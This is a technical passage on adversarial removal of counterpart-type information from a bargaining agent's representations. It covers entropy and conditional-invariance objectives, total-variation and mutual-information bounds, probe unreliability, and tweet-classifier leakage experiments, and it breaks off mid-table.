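Updating the adversary in every round doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose both networks in the example take very small steps at the same learning rate. Then *w*₂² + *v*² stays constant, so the pair moves around a circle instead of settling at zero. If *w*₂ starts at 0.5 and *v* at 1, the circle has a radius of 1.12. By the time *v* has fallen to zero, *w*₂ has reached −1.12, so type is more than twice as prominent as when training began. If the adversary learns ten times as fast as the encoder, *w*₂ still reaches −0.59. Large networks don't behave this regularly, but Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, cite analyses of similar contests in which simultaneous gradient steps fail to converge unless the objective includes extra stabilising terms.

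Roy and Boddeti fix this by training the encoder to push the adversary's output towards equal probabilities for every class, which is the output with the highest entropy, or uncertainty. In the example, this goal pulls *w*₂ towards zero from either side, and the weight settles there.

The motivating example for the entropy goal has three classes, the first of which is correct. An adversary that outputs probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50 has the same loss as one that outputs 0.33 for each, even though the uneven output is more informative. This can't happen with two types, because the probability of one fixes the other. It could happen if an engineer wanted to hide finer types, such as human, another company's model and a copy of the agent. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) extends the adversary to attributes with several values or a continuous range.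 With only humans and AIs, the advantage of the entropy goal is that it doesn't reward overshooting.

The evidence that the entropy goal hides more in practice is mixed. Klein and Nabi compare methods on images and personal records, taking most of the figures from earlier papers. On census records, a classifier looking for the hidden attribute reached 65% accuracy under the entropy goal and 68% under the original one. The two goals did equally well on German credit records and a set of face photographs. The only large gap was on the CIFAR-100 image set, where the classifier reached 16% under the entropy goal and 80% under the original. The original method's two results on CIFAR-100 are identical to its two results on the German credit data, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

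### Full or conditional invariance

The information an encoder learns to remove depends on the adversary's inputs. Madras and colleagues compare an adversary that receives only the representation with one that also receives the task label. The first pushes the encoder towards full invariance, and the second towards invariance conditional on the label.

Madras and colleagues replace the logarithmic type loss with a score that the adversary tries to raise and the encoder tries to lower. Restated for counterparts, the score for full invariance is 1 minus the sum of the adversary's average error on humans and its average error on AIs. A perfect adversary scores 1, and one that always answers "human" scores 0 even if four in five counterparts are human, because it is wrong about every AI. They argue that the logarithmic loss can guide the adversary wrongly when one group is much larger, though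 they admit that their own score can be hard to optimise with gradients.

For conditional invariance, the score is 2 minus the sum of the average errors in all four combinations of type and label. Suppose that the label says whether a counterpart would accept 3 units out of 10, and that this is true of 80% of AIs and 20% of humans. Suppose also that the representation contains this label and nothing else. An adversary can answer "AI" whenever the label is yes, and it will be wrong about 20% of each type:

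- Under the first score it gets 1 − (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.6, so training pushes the encoder to blur the label.
- Under the second score it is right about every AI and wrong about every human among those who would accept, and the reverse among those who would refuse. It gets 2 − (0 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 0, and training leaves the label alone.

The second agent therefore tracks which counterparts would accept a low offer, while training discourages it from using any further sign that a counterpart is an AI. Madras and colleagues also give an objective that keeps only the terms for one label value. An engineer could use it to hide type among the counterparts who would accept 3 units, the ones the agent can exploit.

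Madras and colleagues prove that the best possible adversary's score limits how differently any decision based on the representation can treat the two groups. They tested the objectives on census records, predicting income with gender as the protected attribute. At a given level of unfairness on a measure, training for that measure tended to give the best accuracy, most clearly when unfairness was low. At higher levels the advantage was uneven, which they attribute to unstable training.

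The choice of objective also changes what counts as leakage. In a second experiment, on health insurance records, they trained with the label-conditioned objective and then fitted a separate classifier to predict whether patients were over 70. Its accuracy was 76.1%, compared with about 74% for always guessing the more common answer. Some of that gap may be legitimate, because the objective allows the representation to retain the label, a measure of a patient's risk of death, and older patients are more likely to be at risk. Testing for conditional invariance therefore requires running a new probe separately within each label group.

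### What could serve as the label

For a bargaining agent, the natural label is the lowest share a counterpart would accept. The agent can't observe this minimum, but the engineers can know it if they set it themselves. They can program it into an artificial counterpart, or pay a human player only for earnings above an assigned minimum, much as Qian and colleagues assigned private chip values to their players. Grouping the possible minimums into a few bands would put enough cases of both types in each.

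Labels based on past behaviour are easier to collect but riskier. If agents have been demanding 7 from AIs, an AI's best reply is to demand 3, so a record of which counterparts settled for 3 would partly reflect the discrimination. Conditional invariance with that label would allow the convention to persist. A label such as "the demand that earned the most last time" has the same problem.

### Assembling the parts for a bargaining agent

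Nobody has reported training a bargaining agent in this way. The design below is adapted from systems that classify images, records and text, or that fine-tune language models on fixed answers.

The adversary needs true type labels, which have to come from arranged games in which the engineers know who is playing. The labels on players' screens are unreliable for this, since Godazgar and colleagues labelled human counterparts "AI". The conditions for people and AIs should otherwise match. If the human games came from one website and the AI games from another, the adversary could learn the difference between the websites, and the encoder would learn to hide that difference instead. The AI side also needs many different models, because an encoder trained to hide the style of only two may fail to hide the style of a third. People who let a chatbot write their messages are harder to label, and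 the engineers must decide which type they belong to. The entropy goal reduces the need for labels. Roy and Boddeti note that only the adversary needs them, so the encoder could also learn from ordinary negotiations where nobody knows the counterpart's type.

The adversary must read the vector that the policy acts on. In a small purpose-built agent, this can be a single vector between two separate networks. Language models have no such obvious dividing line, because they process text through a stack of layers, called blocks, and keep a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. Santos-Grueiro attached the adversary to the output of the last block at the last token, just before the model chooses the next token. Santos-Grueiro reasoned that an adversary at an early layer could damage basic language ability, while one placed too late could leave parts of the decision unconstrained.

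For an agent that writes whole messages, an adversary that reads only the vector at the last token of the prompt is probably not enough. When a language model generates its second token, it uses vectors from earlier layers for all the preceding text, which an adversary at the last block does not read. Type could therefore influence a demand near the end of a sentence without passing through the protected vector. The adversary would have to read every position at which the model generates a token, as well as any notes the agent keeps between rounds.

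Elazar and Goldberg's encoder processed a single tweet from start to finish, and their adversary received its final state. A negotiation spans many messages, and some of Mitropolsky and colleagues' judges needed several turns to identify a partner, so an encoder trained only on opening messages could still expose type later. It would be safer to train the adversary on representations from every round, each covering the full history. If the agent encodes and stores each message separately, the adversary needs the whole store as input, because the policy can combine vectors that individually reveal little.

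The systems above all have a known correct output for the task, such as a digit or an income bracket. A bargaining agent could also be trained with supervision, by imitating a record of successful demands. But if those demands followed the convention of asking AIs for 7, the task loss would directly reward the agent for copying that convention. With reinforcement learning, the agent learns from what it earns instead of from a record, but it can still discover the convention, as the boat-race learners of Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues learned to use colour.

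Reinforcement learning also makes the adversary harder to train. Rewards vary with luck, so the task gradient is noisy, and the data change whenever the policy does. A new policy may make offers or ask questions to which people and AIs respond differently, producing cues that were absent from the adversary's earlier training data. The reversed gradient affects only how the encoder processes a conversation and doesn't discourage the policy from eliciting revealing answers, so the adversary needs fresh games throughout training.

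The adversary's design also limits the protection that training provides. Santos-Grueiro used a two-layer network as the adversary and claims protection only against classifiers of roughly that complexity. To avoid relying on a weak adversary, *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength.

### What λ buys

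The ten-unit game shows how λ sets the tradeoff between earnings and removal. Suppose half the counterparts are AIs that settle for 3 and half are humans who insist on 5. An agent that knows type demands 7 from AIs and 5 from humans, and averages 6 units. An agent that doesn't know type does best by demanding 5 from everyone, and averages 5. If the representation keeps only enough information to predict type with 90% accuracy, an agent that acts on the prediction averages 5.65 units, because it sometimes demands 7 from a human and gets nothing.

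If the task loss is simply minus the units earned, training raises the sum of the units and λ times the adversary's loss. With the best possible adversary, the sums are:

| Representation | Units earned | Adversary's loss | Sum at λ = 1 | Sum at λ = 1.5 | Sum at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals type fully | 6.00 | 0.00 | **6.00** | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Allows 90% accuracy | 5.65 | 0.33 | 5.98 | **6.14** | 6.95 |
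| Hides type fully | 5.00 | 0.69 | 5.69 | 6.04 | **7.77** |

With λ = 1, the version that reveals type still has the highest sum. With λ = 1.5, the blurred version does, so an encoder can leak a lot of information about type even when training works as intended. With λ = 4, the version that hides type has the highest sum, and the agent earns 1 unit less per game. These values of λ depend on the scale of the rewards. If rewards were measured in hundredths of a unit, λ would have to be 100 times larger for the same effect.

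A value of λ that worked elsewhere is therefore a poor guide. For the same task, Santos-Grueiro chose a representative test strength of 0.06 for one language model and 0.80 for another. Edwards and Storkey found that giving the adversary more weight reduced discrimination up to a point and then made little further difference. Elazar and Goldberg tried values from 0.5 to 5 and found that training on the main task became unstable above 5. An engineer would have to train the agent at several values of λ, freeze each encoder, and compare the agent's reward with how much type information a newly trained probe recovers.

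## Theory: what a defeated adversary proves

If the adversary guesses a counterpart's type no better than chance at the end of training, this shows only that one particular adversary failed. Engineers could conclude that the agent cannot treat people and AIs differently if they also knew that no adversary of any kind could have done better.

### A decision rule can serve as an adversary

Take an agent that demands either 5 or 7 units. Let *g*(*h*) = 1 if it demands 7 after reading the representation *h*, and 0 if it demands 5. The difference in treatment is

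D(*g*) = | P(*g* = 1 | AI) − P(*g* = 1 | human) |

An agent that demands 7 from 70% of AIs and 30% of humans has D = 0.4.

An adversary *d*(*h*) also outputs 1 or 0, where 1 means "AI". Madras and colleagues score it at 1 minus the sum of its error rates on the two types. Its error rate on AIs is 1 − P(*d* = 1 | AI) and its error rate on humans is P(*d* = 1 | human), so the score simplifies to

S(*d*) = P(*d* = 1 | AI) − P(*d* = 1 | human)

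Apart from the absolute value, S and D are the same expression, and the proof rests on that. If the agent demands 7 more often from AIs, let the adversary answer "AI" whenever the agent demands 7. If the agent demands 7 more often from humans, let it answer "AI" whenever the agent demands 5. In both cases the adversary's score equals D(*g*). The best possible adversary, *d*\*, scores at least as high as this copycat, so

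S(*d*\*) ≥ D(*g*) for every rule *g*

In the example, some adversary must score at least 0.4. Conversely, if no adversary can score above 0.1, any policy built on this encoder must demand 7 from AIs and from humans at rates within 10 percentage points of each other.

The limit is also as tight as possible, because a hostile owner could install *d*\* itself as the policy, so S(*d*\*) is the largest difference in treatment that the representation allows. This is the total variation distance between the two distributions of *h*, and it equals 2*a* − 1 when the best adversary has accuracy *a* on equal numbers of humans and AIs. An agent that follows the convention of demanding 7 from apparent AIs and 5 from apparent humans then has an average gap of 2(2*a* − 1) = 4*a* − 2 units, as in the opening example.

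The argument also covers agents that choose at random. If the agent demands 7 with probability 0.3 after reading a given *h*, the copycat answers "AI" with probability 0.3. With more than two possible demands, the limit applies to the probability of any set of demands, such as "6 or more".

The guarantee requires the policy to get all its information about the counterpart from *h*. Creager (2023), a co-author of the original paper, includes this condition in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, where he restates the guarantee for predictions "computed from the representation alone". The guarantee doesn't cover a policy that also reads a log of response times, however good the encoder is.

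Madras and colleagues prove a similar result for conditional invariance, where the adversary also receives the task label. An adversary that copies the agent's demands within each label group, reversing them where necessary, has a score equal to the sum of the differences in treatment within the two groups. If the best possible score is zero, the agent therefore treats AIs and humans with the same label alike. The overall difference can still be large. If 80% of AIs and 20% of humans would accept 3 units, an agent that demands 7 from exactly those counterparts makes that demand of AIs 60 percentage points more often than of humans.

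Penalising one policy's demands directly, and leaving the representation alone, gives no guarantee about the next policy's demands. Madras and colleagues observe that an ideal adversary that reads only the final decision and the label does the same job as such a penalty. To test whether fairness carries over, they used the health insurance records, again with age as the protected attribute. They froze each encoder and trained new classifiers, with no fairness goal, to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. For each kind, they measured the gap in error rates between older and younger patients among those who had made the claim, and added the same gap among those who hadn't. With the encoder trained against an adversary that read the representation, this sum was about 20% lower on average than for classifiers trained on the raw records, and it was the lowest of the five methods on seven of the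 ten tasks. An adversary that read only decisions did about as well as a simple fairness penalty, and neither improved much on the baseline.

The improvement falls well short of invariance. For one kind of claim, the sum was still 0.439, compared with 0.510 for the raw records. At least one of the two groups must therefore have had a gap of about 0.22 or more, and by the copycat argument an adversary could have scored that much within that group. The encoder in these experiments received the patient's age group as an input, which makes it easier to cancel differences between groups. A deployed bargaining agent would have no such label for its counterpart.

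### What the trained adversary leaves open

The theorem's limit depends on S(*d*\*), the score of the best possible adversary. The trained adversary, *d̂*, satisfies S(*d̂*) ≤ S(*d*\*), so its score gives only a lower bound on S(*d*\*), while a safety claim needs an upper bound. If *d̂* scores 0.05, then S(*d*\*) is at least 0.05 and may be as high as 1. In the sign-flip example, the current adversary was wrong about every counterpart and scored −1, but an adversary with the opposite sign would have scored 1.

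Because the proof uses only one adversary, the copycat, a weaker guarantee requires only the best adversary in a class that contains every rule the policy could follow, along with its reverse. If the policy is a single weighted sum with a cutoff, the best adversary of the same form limits what the policy can do. The guarantee no longer holds if the owner replaces the policy with a deeper network. Gradient training may also fail to find the best adversary in the class. And since the engineers have only a sample of conversations, the best adversary on that sample may differ from the best one on the counterparts the agent will meet.

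Accuracy can mislead even when the probe is perfect. Suppose 80% of counterparts are human and the representation contains one cue, which is present for 60% of AIs and 20% of humans. Out of 100 counterparts, 12 AIs and 16 humans show the cue. The most accurate probe therefore answers "human" whether or not the cue is present, which gives it 80% accuracy and zero leakage. Yet an agent that demands 7 whenever the cue is present does so 40 percentage points more often with AIs than with humans. The score S detects this difference because it weights the two error rates equally, as does accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of humans and AIs.

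The health records may show the same effect. The separate probe was only about two points more accurate than the majority guess, so its accuracy gave little indication that the classifier had an error gap of 0.22.

### The limit in terms of information

Santos-Grueiro derives a limit from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. His two cases are evaluation and deployment, but the same argument applies when the two cases are human and AI counterparts. Mutual information is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and learning the outcome of a fair coin toss provides ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats.

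Let P_AI and P_human be the distributions of the agent's actions towards each type, and let TV be the total variation distance between them. Suppose the types are equally likely, and let *M* be the average of the two distributions. The derivation takes three steps, arranged here slightly more briefly than in the original:

1. The mutual information between action and type equals ½ KL(P_AI ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(P_human ‖ *M*). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome.
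2. *M* lies halfway between the two distributions, at a distance of TV/2 from each. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that a KL divergence is at least twice the square of the total variation distance. Each term is therefore at least 2(TV/2)² = TV²/2, and so is their average.
3. The agent computes its action from the representation, and processing cannot add information about type. If I is the mutual information between representation and type, then I ≥ TV²/2.

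Rearranged, this gives

TV ≤ √(2I)

Suppose the representation contains only a binary signal that matches the counterpart's type 56% of the time. The signal carries about 0.0072 nats, so the formula limits the difference in treatment to √0.0144 ≈ 0.12. The true maximum is 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12, so the formula is nearly exact for weak signals of this kind. It is looser for strong ones. A signal with 90% accuracy carries 0.368 nats, and the formula gives 0.86 when the true maximum is 0.80. For a perfect signal, the formula gives 1.18, which is uninformative because no difference can exceed 1.

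Because the limit on the difference in treatment grows with the square root of I, a small amount of information can allow a large difference. If I is 0.0072 nats, about 1% of what it would take to identify the type with certainty, treatment can differ by up to 12 points. To lower the limit to one point, the engineers would have to get I below 0.00005 nats.

Santos-Grueiro states his theorem in terms of the information in the full interaction history. Training the encoder does not change that limit, because the counterpart's messages reveal as much as they did before. Training does improve the limit in step 3, which uses the information in the representation instead, but that version holds only if everything that influences the action passes through the protected vector. A language model that writes long messages can easily violate this condition, because its later tokens draw on earlier layers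 that the adversary does not read.

### Why a probe cannot supply the number

To use the formula, the engineers need an upper limit on I, and a probe gives them a lower one. A probe's average loss can never fall below the uncertainty about type that remains once *h* is known. With equally likely types, this means

I ≥ 0.693 − (the probe's loss)

A probe with a loss of 0.686 shows that the representation carries at least 0.007 nats of information about type, while a loss of 0.693 shows only that it carries at least zero, which is true of any representation. Training that raises the adversary's loss lowers this estimate but need not change I. The estimate can even become negative, as in the sign-flip example, where the loss was 0.744 and the estimate was −0.05 nats although the representation revealed type completely.

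Santos-Grueiro accepts that a failed probe doesn't show that the type information is gone. He still argues for training against probes of limited complexity, because gradient descent tends to find simple features first. If the simple traces of type are gone, a policy that depends on type has to rely on something more complicated and becomes harder to learn. The argument is plausible, and it gives a reason to prefer an encoder that defeats moderately complex probes to one that doesn't. But it relies on a tendency of training that a large enough reward for telling the types apart could overcome.

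An engineer who wants a true upper limit could restrict the representation. If the encoder must output one of eight codes, for example, the engineer can count how often each code occurs with humans and with AIs and calculate the total variation distance directly. The only remaining error is sampling error, which more conversations reduce. The agent would then have to bargain using only one of eight possible summaries of its counterpart.

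### Conditions that the information bound needs

Santos-Grueiro's theorem is stated for any fixed probability of each case, but the proof assumes that the two are equally likely. Suppose that 1% of counterparts are AIs and that the agent's actions reveal type completely, with a demand of 7 for every AI and 5 for every human. The true difference in treatment is 1. But type was nearly certain beforehand, so the actions remove little uncertainty and I is only about 0.056 nats. The formula therefore wrongly gives √0.112 ≈ 0.33.

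A remark after the proof says that the constant depends on the proportions without giving it. The same three steps produce one. If a share *p* of counterparts are AIs, the average distribution lies at a distance of (1 − *p*)TV from P_AI and *p*TV from P_human, and the result is

TV ≤ √( I / (2*p*(1 − *p*)) )

At *p* = ½ this is the original formula. At *p* = 0.01 it gives 1.68 for the example, which is correct but useless. It is better to measure I on a set with equal numbers of humans and AIs. The total variation distance doesn't depend on how common the types are, so the original formula then applies.

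The theorem's last step goes from actions to risk. Santos-Grueiro claims that if every loss lies between 0 and B, the agent's average losses in the two cases differ by at most B√(2I). This is true if the same action has the same loss in both cases. Santos-Grueiro lets the loss depend on the case, but the proof uses one case's loss function for both.

Suppose a bargaining agent demands 7 units from everyone, while AIs settle for 3 and humans insist on 5. The agent's actions contain no information about type, so the theorem would imply equal results, but the agent earns 7 from every AI and nothing from any human. Correcting the theorem requires adding the average difference in loss between the two types when the action is the same. This term does not shrink when the encoder hides type, because it comes from how the counterparts respond, and invariance limits only differences in the agent's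 actions.

The appendix also introduces a factor of 2 partway through and drops it at the end by convention. This error is harmless because the factor is unnecessary when the loss is never negative.

### When the task itself predicts type

Even an accurate adversary can train the encoder badly, because it may have learned to detect something other than what the engineers want to remove. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even under conditions chosen to favour the probe.

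They assume that the representation separates concept features, which change when the concept changes in the input, from task features, which don't. They also assume that the concept features alone are always enough to identify the concept. They prove that a probe will still use task features as well if those features happen to predict the concept among the hardest cases, the ones closest to the dividing line.

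As a small example, suppose that each counterpart has a style score, positive for AIs and negative for humans, and a concession score, positive for those who would accept 3 units. There are four equally common kinds of counterpart. The last two columns are for two possible encoders, discussed below.

| Counterpart | Style | Concessions | Clean encoder | Blended encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that accepts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
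| Human that accepts | −2 | 5 | 5 | 2.12 |
| Human that refuses | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| AI that refuses | 2 | −5 | −5 | −2.12 |

A probe could use style alone to identify type with 100% accuracy, and the nearest cases would lie 1 unit from its dividing line. A max-margin classifier places the line so that the nearest cases are as far away as possible. Here it gives concessions one-sixth of the weight of style, which increases the distance to 1.15 without reducing accuracy. Under mild conditions, ordinary logistic training approaches the same solution if it runs long enough.

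This causes a problem for methods that delete whatever the probe has found. Null-space projection trains a linear probe, removes the direction it uses from the representation, and repeats the process with a new probe. In the example, the first step leaves a mixture of six parts concessions to one part style, with the style reversed. The step meant to remove style would therefore make an agent that had used only concessions depend on style. Kumar and colleagues prove that later steps cannot undo this damage and that enough of them can erase the entire representation.

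A related problem is that adversarial training can favour an encoder that mixes style into its output without raising the adversary's accuracy. Suppose the encoder must reduce each counterpart to a single number, from which the policy decides whether to demand 7. A clean encoder outputs the concession score, while a blended encoder adds style to the concession score and divides by √2. An adversary that can set only one cutoff reaches at most 75% accuracy with either encoder, because blending leaves the four kinds of counterpart in the same order. But the blended encoder separates counterparts who accept the demand from those who refuse by a wider margin, 1.41 instead of 1, so its task loss is lower.

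The blended encoder would make the agent treat counterparts differently because of how they write. Suppose an AI would accept 3 units but writes in a strongly human style, with a score of −2. The encoder gives it (1 − 2)/√2 ≈ −0.71, so the agent predicts that it would refuse. Kumar and colleagues prove that such an encoder exists whenever the concept features also predict the task label among the hardest cases. Under stronger conditions, it also does better on the combined objective than the clean encoder, so training would move away from the clean encoder even if it started there.

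Adversarial training can also hurt task performance. If the adversary has learned to predict the counterpart's type from concessions, its reversed gradient pushes the encoder to obscure them, along with any stylistic cues the adversary uses.

Whether that blurring counts as damage depends on the aim. Kumar and colleagues want to remove only features that the concept causes, so they count any loss of task features as a failure. Conditional invariance is closer to their aim than full invariance, which requires the blurring. Even the clean encoder in the table is not fully invariant, because a probe that can set several cutoffs identifies every counterpart's type from the concession score.

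The proofs also assume fixed features, a linear layer on top of them, and a max-margin objective, none of which real encoders have.

### What happened on four datasets

Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments without these assumptions. None of them involved human-or-AI labels. With RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, as the encoder for the three real datasets, they tried to remove

- negation words such as "never" from a classifier that decides whether one sentence contradicts another (the MultiNLI dataset);
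- the author's gender from a classifier that detects whether a tweet mentions another user;
- the author's race, estimated from wording and location, from a classifier of a tweet's sentiment;
- sentence length from a classifier that detects number words, in artificial text built from simpler word vectors.

In each dataset they varied how often the task label and the concept label agreed, from 50% (no correlation) upwards.

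The tests of null-space projection began with classifiers trained on data that contained only one value of the concept, so the concept could not help them with the task. A sound method should leave such a classifier unchanged. On the artificial text, task accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of random guessing, at every level of correlation. On MultiNLI, it fell to 50% at every level of correlation except 50%. On the two sets of tweets, it ended below 60% whenever the labels were correlated. Stopping early didn't help. At 80% agreement on the artificial text, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh projection, and by then changing only a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

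They tried adversarial removal at a range of strengths and kept the most effective one. They measured reliance on the concept by accuracy on cases where the usual correlation breaks, such as contradictions without a negation word. If a clean classifier gets 80% of these right and another gets 60%, the second has a "spuriousness score" of 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. On MultiNLI, adversarial training lowered the score compared with ordinary training but left it well above zero. On both sets of tweets it made no significant difference. On the artificial text, adversarial training produced a positive score, even though ordinary training had produced a score of zero. When they applied adversarial removal to a clean MultiNLI classifier, its score rose at every level of correlation.

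A weakness of the spuriousness score is that a classifier generally damaged by removal will also do worse on these cases, whether or not it uses the concept. On the artificial text, the researchers could edit sentence length and directly measure how the predictions changed, and the score had a correlation of 0.83 with that measure. They had no such check on the other datasets, so some of the apparent reliance on negation, gender or race may be a general loss of accuracy.

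After adversarial training on MultiNLI, probe accuracy stopped falling at roughly the level of agreement between the task and concept labels. At 80% agreement, a probe that detects only the task label can be right 80% of the time. This accuracy is therefore equally consistent with removing the concept's own features and with failing to remove them. Only separate probes within each label group could distinguish these outcomes.

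The clean-classifier test is easy to apply to agents. An engineer could train an agent against humans only, so that distinguishing types doesn't help it, then apply the removal method and check whether the agent begins to respond to style. Kumar and colleagues also suggest training on pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept. Here, that would mean writing the same offers and arguments once in a human style and once in a model's, and training the encoder to represent both alike. This removes the correlation from the data without a probe, but it covers only the style differences that the rewriters thought of.

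They also suggest enforcing fairness on the predictions, where it is easier to define and check. This conflicts with the advice of Madras and colleagues, who wanted to protect the representation because someone else would train the next classifier. An engineer who controls the agent's policy for as long as it is in use needs that protection less.

### The price of not knowing

When the types really do differ, full invariance forces prediction errors, even if the method achieves it perfectly. Suppose again that 80% of AIs and 20% of humans would accept 3 units, and that the agent has to predict who would. Under full invariance, it must answer "yes" for the same share *q* of both types. It is then wrong about at least |0.8 − *q*| of the AIs and |*q* − 0.2| of the humans. These add up to at least 0.6 for any *q*. With equal numbers of each type, the agent is therefore wrong at least 30% of the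 time, whatever encoder it uses. If the encoder leaks enough information for the two "yes" shares to differ by 0.2, the minimum falls to 20%. Conditional invariance imposes no such minimum, since a perfect prediction satisfies it.

How much the errors reduce an agent's earnings depends on the bargain. Suppose that every counterpart accepts a demand of 5, while 90% of AIs and 50% of humans accept a demand of 6. An agent that knows its counterpart's type should demand 6 from AIs, which earns 5.4 on average. It should demand 5 from humans, because demanding 6 would earn only 3 on average. With equal numbers of AIs and humans, it averages 5.2. An agent that cannot tell them apart would average 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 if it demanded 6, so it demands 5 and earns 5.

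A third agent, which meets conditional invariance, knows which counterparts would accept 6 but learns nothing further about their type. The average results per game are:

| Agent | Agent earns | AI counterpart gets | Human counterpart gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows type | 5.2 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Knows neither | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Knows who would accept 6 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The agent blind to counterpart type earns 0.2 units less per game than the one that sees it, while AI counterparts earn 1.4 more. They gain more than the agent loses because one in ten of them would have refused the demand of 6, leaving both sides with nothing. The agent that knows who would accept 6 earns the most, and knowing type as well would not help it. Its human counterparts do worse than those of either other agent, since half of them face a demand of 6.

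These results depend on the mix of counterparts. A blind agent switches to demanding 6 units from everyone once AIs make up more than five-sixths of the population. At 90% AIs, it earns 5.16 units on average. Its human counterparts average 2 units, because half of them refuse and the other half keep 4. An agent that knew their type would have left them with 5. In such a population, hiding type removes the discrimination by giving people the terms the agent would otherwise have offered only to AIs.

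The same threshold applies to an agent with an imperfect signal. With equal numbers of each type, demanding 6 from an apparent AI raises expected earnings only if the signal is right more than five-sixths of the time (about 83%). An agent that only wants to maximise its earnings would therefore ignore a signal with 56% accuracy, but an owner who wanted to disadvantage AIs could still use it to create a 12-point difference in treatment.

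## Experiments on text classifiers: fresh probes after adversarial removal

The limits derived above depend on the best possible adversary, but training produces an adversary that may be much weaker. Only experiments can show how large the difference is. Most experiments have used short texts and tried to hide the author's race, gender or age. None used human-or-AI labels, and the analogy with counterpart type is closest when the wording strongly reveals the attribute.

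### Tweets and a second classifier

Elazar and Goldberg gave their networks two tasks using tweets. In the sentiment task, the network had to tell whether the emojis the researchers had removed from a tweet were positive or negative. In the mention task, it had to tell whether a tweet had named another user, after the researchers had removed any such names. Neither task is inherently connected with race, gender or age.

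The race labels came from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. An earlier statistical model had estimated each user's race from location and vocabulary, and Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets labeled with more than 80% confidence. The attribute was in effect dialect, either African-American or Standard American English. They call this an extreme case because the network reads the same vocabulary that helped produce the labels. Gender and age came from a smaller corpus of 436 users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. In each setting they trained on about 160,000 tweets and tested on 10,000. Both groups were equally common under each task label, so guessing scores 50%.

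The encoder was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and returns its final state. The adversary had one hidden layer of 300 units and was trained through gradient reversal. Afterwards, Elazar and Goldberg froze the encoder and trained a fresh probe with the same architecture as the adversary, on the same tweets. This was the hardest test they could give the probe, because it had to learn from the same vectors that the adversary had helped remove information from. Its only advantage over the adversary was that the encoder no longer changed in response.

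The table gives the results as percentages. For race with sentiment, Elazar and Goldberg state the adversary's accuracy directly. For the other settings, the gaps they report between the adversary and the probe show how far the adversary's accuracy was from 50%, but not whether it was above or below.

| Attribute and task | Fresh probe, no adversary | Adversary after training | Fresh probe after removal | Task accuracy without / with adversary |
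|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, sentiment | 64.5 | 49.0 | 56.0 | 67.4 / 64.7 |
| Race, mention | 71.5 | 50 ± 3.9 | 63.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| Gender, mention | 60.1 | 50 ± 0.5 | 58.5 | 77.5 / 75.6 |
| Age, mention | 59.4 | 50 ± 0.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 / 72.5 |

The fresh probe was more accurate in every setting than the adversary, whose accuracy alone would have suggested that removal had almost succeeded. Adversarial training cut the leakage of race in the sentiment task from 14.5 points to 6, but that of gender only from 10.1 to 8.5. The largest remaining leak was for race in the mention task, where the probe was 63.1% accurate. At that accuracy, a policy that copied the probe could give one group a particular treatment 26 percentage points more often than the other.

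The encoder failed to remove demographic information even from the tweets it was trained on, so overfitting to those tweets does not explain the leakage. Elazar and Goldberg trained probes on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The probes scored 62.2% and 64.3% for race, 58.1% for gender and 59.7% for age. Elazar and Goldberg also tested race with sentiment on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, and the probe scored 59.7%, compared with 56.0% on the original test tweets. The higher figure is the better guide for an agent in use, because every message it receives is new.

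In these datasets, the task label was uncorrelated with the attribute, which is unrealistic. In another version, 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one group and 80% of the tweets with the other sentiment came from the other group, the same proportions as in the example where 80% of AIs and 20% of humans would accept 3 units. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested the probes on balanced data so that the probes couldn't succeed by detecting sentiment alone. The probe recovered race 73.5% of the time without an adversary and 60.6% of the time with one. More of the attribute therefore remains after adversarial removal when the task correlates with it, as a bargaining agent's task probably does.

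### Where the remaining information was

To find the source of the leak, Elazar and Goldberg swapped parts between a leaky encoder and a less leaky one. Each encoder had a table of word vectors and a recurrent part that combined them. The probe scored 64.5% when both parts came from the leaky encoder. Replacing only the recurrent part lowered the score to 59.3%, while replacing only the word vectors raised it to 67.8%. Most of the leak therefore came from the way the network combined words, which a filter on single words would miss.

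The word vectors still contributed, apparently because of rare words. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment ten times with different random starts. At least nine of the ten probes agreed on the label for 946 tweets, and that label was correct for 776 of them. Words found only in these tweets were significantly rarer than words found only in tweets on which the probes split evenly. An encoder gets few chances during training to neutralise a word that seldom appears. Rare words could also reveal AI counterparts, since *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* found them to be the clearest sign of machine text.

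Those counts also show that leakage can be very uneven. The probes agreed on under a tenth of the tweets and were right on 82% of those, although average accuracy was only 56%. If each probe scored about 56% overall, those tweets accounted for close to half of the correct answers above chance. The ten probes read ten separately trained encoders, so a single agent could not check for agreement in this way. Still, an agent with low average leakage might recognise a minority of its counterparts with some confidence. In the earlier example, discrimination benefited the agent only if the signal was right more than about 83% of the time. A signal that is useless on average could come close to that threshold for some counterparts.

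### Stronger adversaries

To test whether a stronger adversary would reduce leakage, Elazar and Goldberg enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, changed the weight λ, and trained the encoder against several adversaries with different random starts. The table shows leakage in points above chance for the best setting of each kind. Race leakage is from the sentiment task, and gender and age leakage are from the mention task.

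| Training | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 14.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
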